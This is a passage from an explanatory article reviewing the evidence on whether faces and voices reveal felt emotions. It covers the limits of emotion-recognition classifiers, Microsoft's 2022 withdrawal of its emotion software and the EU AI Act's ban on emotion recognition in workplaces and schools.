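*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence on facial expressions of anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. In a typical study, researchers show people a film clip or describe an event, ask them what they feel, and record their faces. Trained coders then note each visible movement without naming an emotion. The face researchers expect for anger, which most people would call a scowl, has lowered brows, raised upper eyelids, and tightened lids and lips.

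The largest summary that Barrett and colleagues cite pooled 76 studies with 4,487 participants. The expected facial expression appeared in 22 percent of emotional episodes on average, and in 11 to 35 percent for individual emotions. The strength of the emotion correlated only weakly with the strength of the expression, at 0.31 on average.

How often people scowl when angry depends on what counts as a scowl. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in emotion expression research outlined in new report*, Barrett puts the figure at about 25 percent. Pocket's *Facial expressions do not reveal emotions* gives about 35 percent, but that includes people who made only some of the movements. On either figure, angry people usually did something else with their faces, such as crying, smiling or widening their eyes.

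Researchers know much less about how often people scowl without being angry. Barrett mentions concentration as a cause, and the Pocket article adds gas, but most studies don't report how often the expected face appeared when the emotion was absent. This rate matters because where anger is rare, even occasional scowls of concentration could outnumber the angry ones.

Many psychologists have treated the Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes, as a spontaneous sign of real happiness. Barrett and colleagues describe two field studies of judo fighters who had just won a match. In the first, 8 of 55 winners produced a Duchenne smile, all of them while interacting with other people. In the second, 25 of 119 did. Interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than the fighter's reported happiness did. People can also produce a Duchenne smile on purpose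 when they aren't happy.

Barrett and colleagues conclude that these faces are too unreliable and unspecific to justify inferring a person's emotional state from them, in the laboratory or in everyday life. They think facial movements do carry meaning, but that it depends on context, such as who else is present, what just happened and how the person slept. A classifier that receives a cropped photo has none of that information.

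### The case for basic emotions

According to Ekman's theory, a few emotions evolved with their own facial signals, which people everywhere produce and recognise. Its defenders think that each emotion has a typical face, but that people depart from it when they hide the emotion, follow social rules about showing it, or use a local variant. On this view, an employee who smiles at the boss while angry is covering up a scowl. Barrett and colleagues prefer theories on which there may be no standard face to cover up. On these theories, people scowl in anger when scowling helps, and smile or stare when that helps more.

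A low rate of scowling doesn't refute Ekman's theory, because any missing scowl could have been hidden. It is still a problem for anyone using a classifier, which can't detect a hidden scowl. To tell the theories apart, researchers would need to test whether the emotion or the situation better predicts the facial expression. Barrett and colleagues note that experiments almost always compare the common view with chance and rarely with a specific alternative.

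Later meta-analyses haven't ended the disagreement. In *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) pooled studies of the same six emotions. The average effect size for an emotion occurring together with its full predicted expression was 0.13, rising to 0.23 when they included partial expressions. The correlation between the intensity of the reported emotion and that of the facial expression was 0.30. The link was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise. They conclude that the six emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted expressions.

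A published reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), draws the opposite conclusion from the same data. It describes the association as up to 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology, and larger than 76 percent of the meta-analytic effects in social and personality psychology. It also argues that Durán and Fernández-Dols left some relevant studies out of their main analyses, including those that compared the same person at different moments and those that measured amusement as a form of happiness. It predicts that a more complete set of studies would show a stronger association.

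Both sides can be right about the number, because a correlation of 0.30 is respectable evidence for a theory and very little help in judging one person. Suppose the felt and the visible intensity of anger both follow a bell curve. If someone's face shows more anger than average, the probability that they feel more anger than average is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

With r = 0.30 this is 60 percent, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. Reaching 80 percent would take a correlation of 0.81.

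The two camps may also disagree less than their arguments suggest. *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions*, a forum post that reviews books by both, finds that each correctly refutes a view that the other doesn't quite hold. Some evolutionary researchers no longer require every evolved emotion to have its own facial expression. *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions* argues that an emotion comes with an expression only if showing it did our ancestors more good than harm. Parents, for example, benefit from showing their children that they fear a dangerous animal. Jealousy, envy and regret appear to have no distinctive facial expression, so even an ideal classifier couldn't detect them from the face alone.

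### Many emotions and several cultures

Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner argue that people have dozens of emotions, which blend into one another and which the face expresses in complex ways. They reject both the list of six emotions and the idea that faces reveal little. Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024), in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, tested this view on 45,231 webcam recordings of people watching short videos of events such as births, accidents and practical jokes. The viewers chose from 34 emotion words to describe what they felt. Their answers showed at least 21 distinct kinds of feeling that English-language and Japanese participants shared, and facial reactions predicted 12 of them.

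The strength of the prediction depended on how many faces went into it. From one person's reaction, a model predicted the average feeling that a video evoked with a correlation of 0.26 in the United States and 0.14 in Japan. When it used the average reaction of many people, the correlations were 0.70 and 0.80. Individual reactions vary a lot, and averaging cancels much of that variation. One American's reaction captured 14.5 percent of the relevant variation in the average American reaction. By the formula that Cowen and colleagues use, N reactions capture

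N × 0.145 / (1 + (N − 1) × 0.145)

of it, which is 63 percent for ten people. A film studio could therefore learn a good deal about how a scene affects audiences from their faces, while learning little about the person in seat 14.

Cowen and colleagues compared each prediction with the reports of other people who had watched the same video, so the 0.26 doesn't quite measure how well a face reveals its owner's feelings. A sincere laugh at a clip that everyone else found sad would count as an error, so the true link could be stronger. But the researchers told participants to use their faces expressively, because some people in pilot tests had said they were holding back. That probably made the faces easier to read than they would be in an office. The Japanese results come from only 61 people. Cowen was at Hume AI, a company that sells software for measuring emotional expression.

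Japanese participants showed many emotions, such as joy and disgust, much less intensely than North Americans and Europeans. A model trained in one country worked poorly in the other, but rescaling the intensity of expressions within each country improved it greatly. A classifier trained on American faces could therefore mistake a delighted Japanese viewer for a calm one.

The evidence from remote communities is much thinner. Ekman asked members of the Fore people of Papua New Guinea to show how their faces would look in various emotional situations. American students who watched videos of nine of them identified posed happiness 73 percent of the time, anger 51 percent and fear 18 percent, when guessing would have given about 17 percent. Other researchers found that Trobriand Islanders, also in Papua New Guinea, read the wide-eyed, gasping "fear" face as a threat. In their review, Barrett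 and colleagues found no study that had measured people's spontaneous facial expressions in such communities during emotional events.

| Question | Basic-emotion view | Barrett and colleagues | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do angry people scowl? | Typically, unless they hide or modify it | In some situations | About 25 percent of the time, or 35 percent with partial scowls |
| Does a scowl mean anger? | Usually | Often not | Few studies have measured this |
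| Does a face mean the same everywhere? | Largely, with local variants | Much less than people assume | Similar patterns in the US, Europe and Japan; conflicting results from remote communities |

### Excitement in the voice

Some researchers think voices reveal arousal (how calm or excited a person is) more reliably than they reveal a particular emotion. The RAVDESS measurements described earlier partly fit this, although they come from actors following instructions. Average pitch was better at separating excited clips from quiet ones than at showing which excited emotion an actor was playing.

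The result for felt emotion was the opposite in the monologues studied by El-Tawil and colleagues, where observers judged the speakers' arousal less accurately than how pleasant they felt. People talking alone may not vary much in excitement, which would make arousal harder to judge. Still, a voice can sound excited to everyone who hears it when the speaker doesn't feel excited, so agreement among listeners about arousal wouldn't show what the speaker felt.

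### Why acted data can't settle it

Acted clips can't show how well a model detects felt emotion, because the dataset doesn't record what the actor felt. *Faking It Isn’t Making It* (Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo, 2025) makes this argument about psychology. It distinguishes between how a felt emotion changes the face, how accurately viewers infer that emotion, and how viewers respond to a face whatever the person feels. Researchers can use posed faces to study only the last, although they have often used them to test accuracy. Four sources of mostly posed photos supplied two thirds of the face perception studies published between 2000 and 2020.

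Some of those photos came from instructions that never mentioned an emotion. For disgust, the researchers told people to wrinkle their nose, part their lips and pull down the lower lip. If viewers then answer "disgust", they have recognised the face that the researchers had in mind. Letting people choose their own pose doesn't solve the problem. Barrett and colleagues found that in studies where students in seven countries posed emotions, the faces matched the expected expressions more closely than in studies of spontaneous faces. People seem to share beliefs about what an emotion looks like, but those beliefs poorly describe what their own faces do.

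Actors' expressions are less predictable when they have a detailed scene to play. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analysed photos of professional actors responding to rich scenarios. Of 13 emotion categories, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with moderate reliability and specificity. This suggests the faces in many posed collections look uniform partly because of the instructions. RAVDESS probably narrowed the range further by keeping only the clearest takes.

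Posed and spontaneous expressions also differ physically. The face has one nerve pathway for deliberate movements and another for involuntary ones. Dawel and colleagues note that after certain kinds of brain damage, some patients can smile on request but don't smile at something pleasant, while for others it's the reverse. *Human perception and biosignal-based identification of posed and spontaneous smiles* recorded healthy people with electrodes on the face and found that posed and spontaneous smiles differ in size and in how fast they appear and fade, which a FER2013 photo can't show. Observers in the study agreed well with the smilers about whether a smile had occurred, but much less about whether it was spontaneous.

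### Testing classifiers against reported feelings

A proper test needs an independent record of the emotion. Barrett and colleagues found no physiological measure that identifies a particular emotion. The skin's electrical conductance, which rises with sweating, can go up, go down or stay the same when people are angry, and it also rises in other emotions. Guessing the emotion from the situation is risky too. In one study, researchers took a cookie away from seven-month-old babies and described the resulting scowls as anger, but the same team later decided that such faces were signs of general distress.

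The remaining option is to ask people what they feel, but some can't put their feelings into words, and others misjudge or misreport them. Self-reports are still the most common measure, and they at least come from the person whose emotion is in question.

*The emotion–facial expression link* (Tcherkassof and Dupré, 2020) compared how well 1,383 human viewers and Affdex, a commercial classifier, could infer felt emotions from 232 videos of people doing a task meant to evoke emotions. Both were poor at inferring what the people in the videos reported feeling. This is a problem for the methods described earlier, because a model that perfectly copies human viewers will also copy their mistakes about felt emotion.

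FaceReader, the commercial program that scored 98.7 percent on one set of posed faces, has a mixed record on self-report. In *Facial obstructions and baseline correction shape affective computing's detection of emotion–behavior relationships*, its score for valence (how pleasant an expression looks) correlated with participants' own ratings at 0.46 in one group and 0.87 in another. In the second group, FaceReader also tracked reported happiness (0.87), anger (0.60) and sadness (0.55). These correlations are much higher than the meta-analyses would suggest, but they come from a single study, and the confidence interval for the 0.46 runs from 0.14 to 0.69. FaceReader's arousal score had no significant correlation with reported arousal in either group.

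*Exploring effects of response biases in affect induction procedures* found no correlation between people's ratings of how pleasant they felt and FaceReader's valence scores. The researchers had tried to put different people in different moods, for example with pleasant images and happy music. By contrast, in *Read My Face* (Höfling, Gerdes and colleagues, 2020), 43 people each looked at pleasant, unpleasant and neutral pictures, and FaceReader's scores changed with the kind of picture.

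The design probably explains much of the difference, since comparing people with themselves cancels any constant error in how the software scores their faces. So there is some support for using these programs to detect whether one person's expression has become more or less pleasant during a session, but much weaker support for using them to infer a stranger's emotion from one clip.

### Microsoft's withdrawal and the EU ban

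Barrett and colleagues (2019) quoted Microsoft's website, which described the emotions its face software detected as "universally communicated with particular facial expressions". Microsoft (2022) later announced that it would stop offering general access to software that infers emotions from faces. It cited privacy, the lack of scientific consensus on what "emotions" are, and the difficulty of generalising across uses, regions and groups of people.

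According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*, new customers lost access to emotion recognition on June 21, 2022, and existing customers had until June 30, 2023. The company kept it for accessibility tools such as Seeing AI, its app for blind people. It also retired its labels for age, gender, smiles and hair, so doubts about emotion science were only part of the motive.

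Emotional AI Lab's *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"* noted that the withdrawal covered only the Azure Face service. For its other products, Microsoft promised only to carefully analyse systems that infer emotions. It has since become easy to ask a general-purpose model, rather than a dedicated emotion service, what a person in a photo is feeling, as the tests described earlier did.

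The European Union went further with its AI Act. Article 5(1)(f), as quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. An EU employer would now need such a reason to install the Chinese office system described earlier.

The Act's justification for the ban is partly scientific. Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (2025) quotes Recital 44, which notes that emotional expressions vary across cultures and situations, "and even within a single individual". The recital also lists three shortcomings of these systems that Barrett and colleagues named in 2019: limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability. The other main reason is the imbalance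 of power between employers or schools and the people they would monitor, an objection that would apply even if the software were accurate.

The European Commission's guidelines distinguish expressions from emotions much as the psychologists do. According to Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses*, software counts as recognising an emotion if it concludes that a person is happy, but not if it only detects a smile. A company could therefore keep the same classifier and change its legal position by reporting "smiling" instead of "happy", which would also describe more accurately what the classifier detects.

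The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* stresses that the Act doesn't ban all emotion recognition. The ban covers workplaces and education, so a call centre can't score its agents' voices for anger, but the ban doesn't stop it from scoring its customers' voices. The scientific objections apply equally to both. Customers may have more reason to worry, because the system is less likely to have earlier recordings of their voices for comparison.

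The ban has applied since February 2, 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of global annual turnover, whichever is higher. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Article 5 prohibited AI practices and compliance guide 2026* describes it as still in place in 2026, with no narrow exceptions, but the Act's own text includes medical and safety exceptions. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, added another banned practice from December 2, 2026, but it concerns AI-generated sexual images, not emotion recognition.
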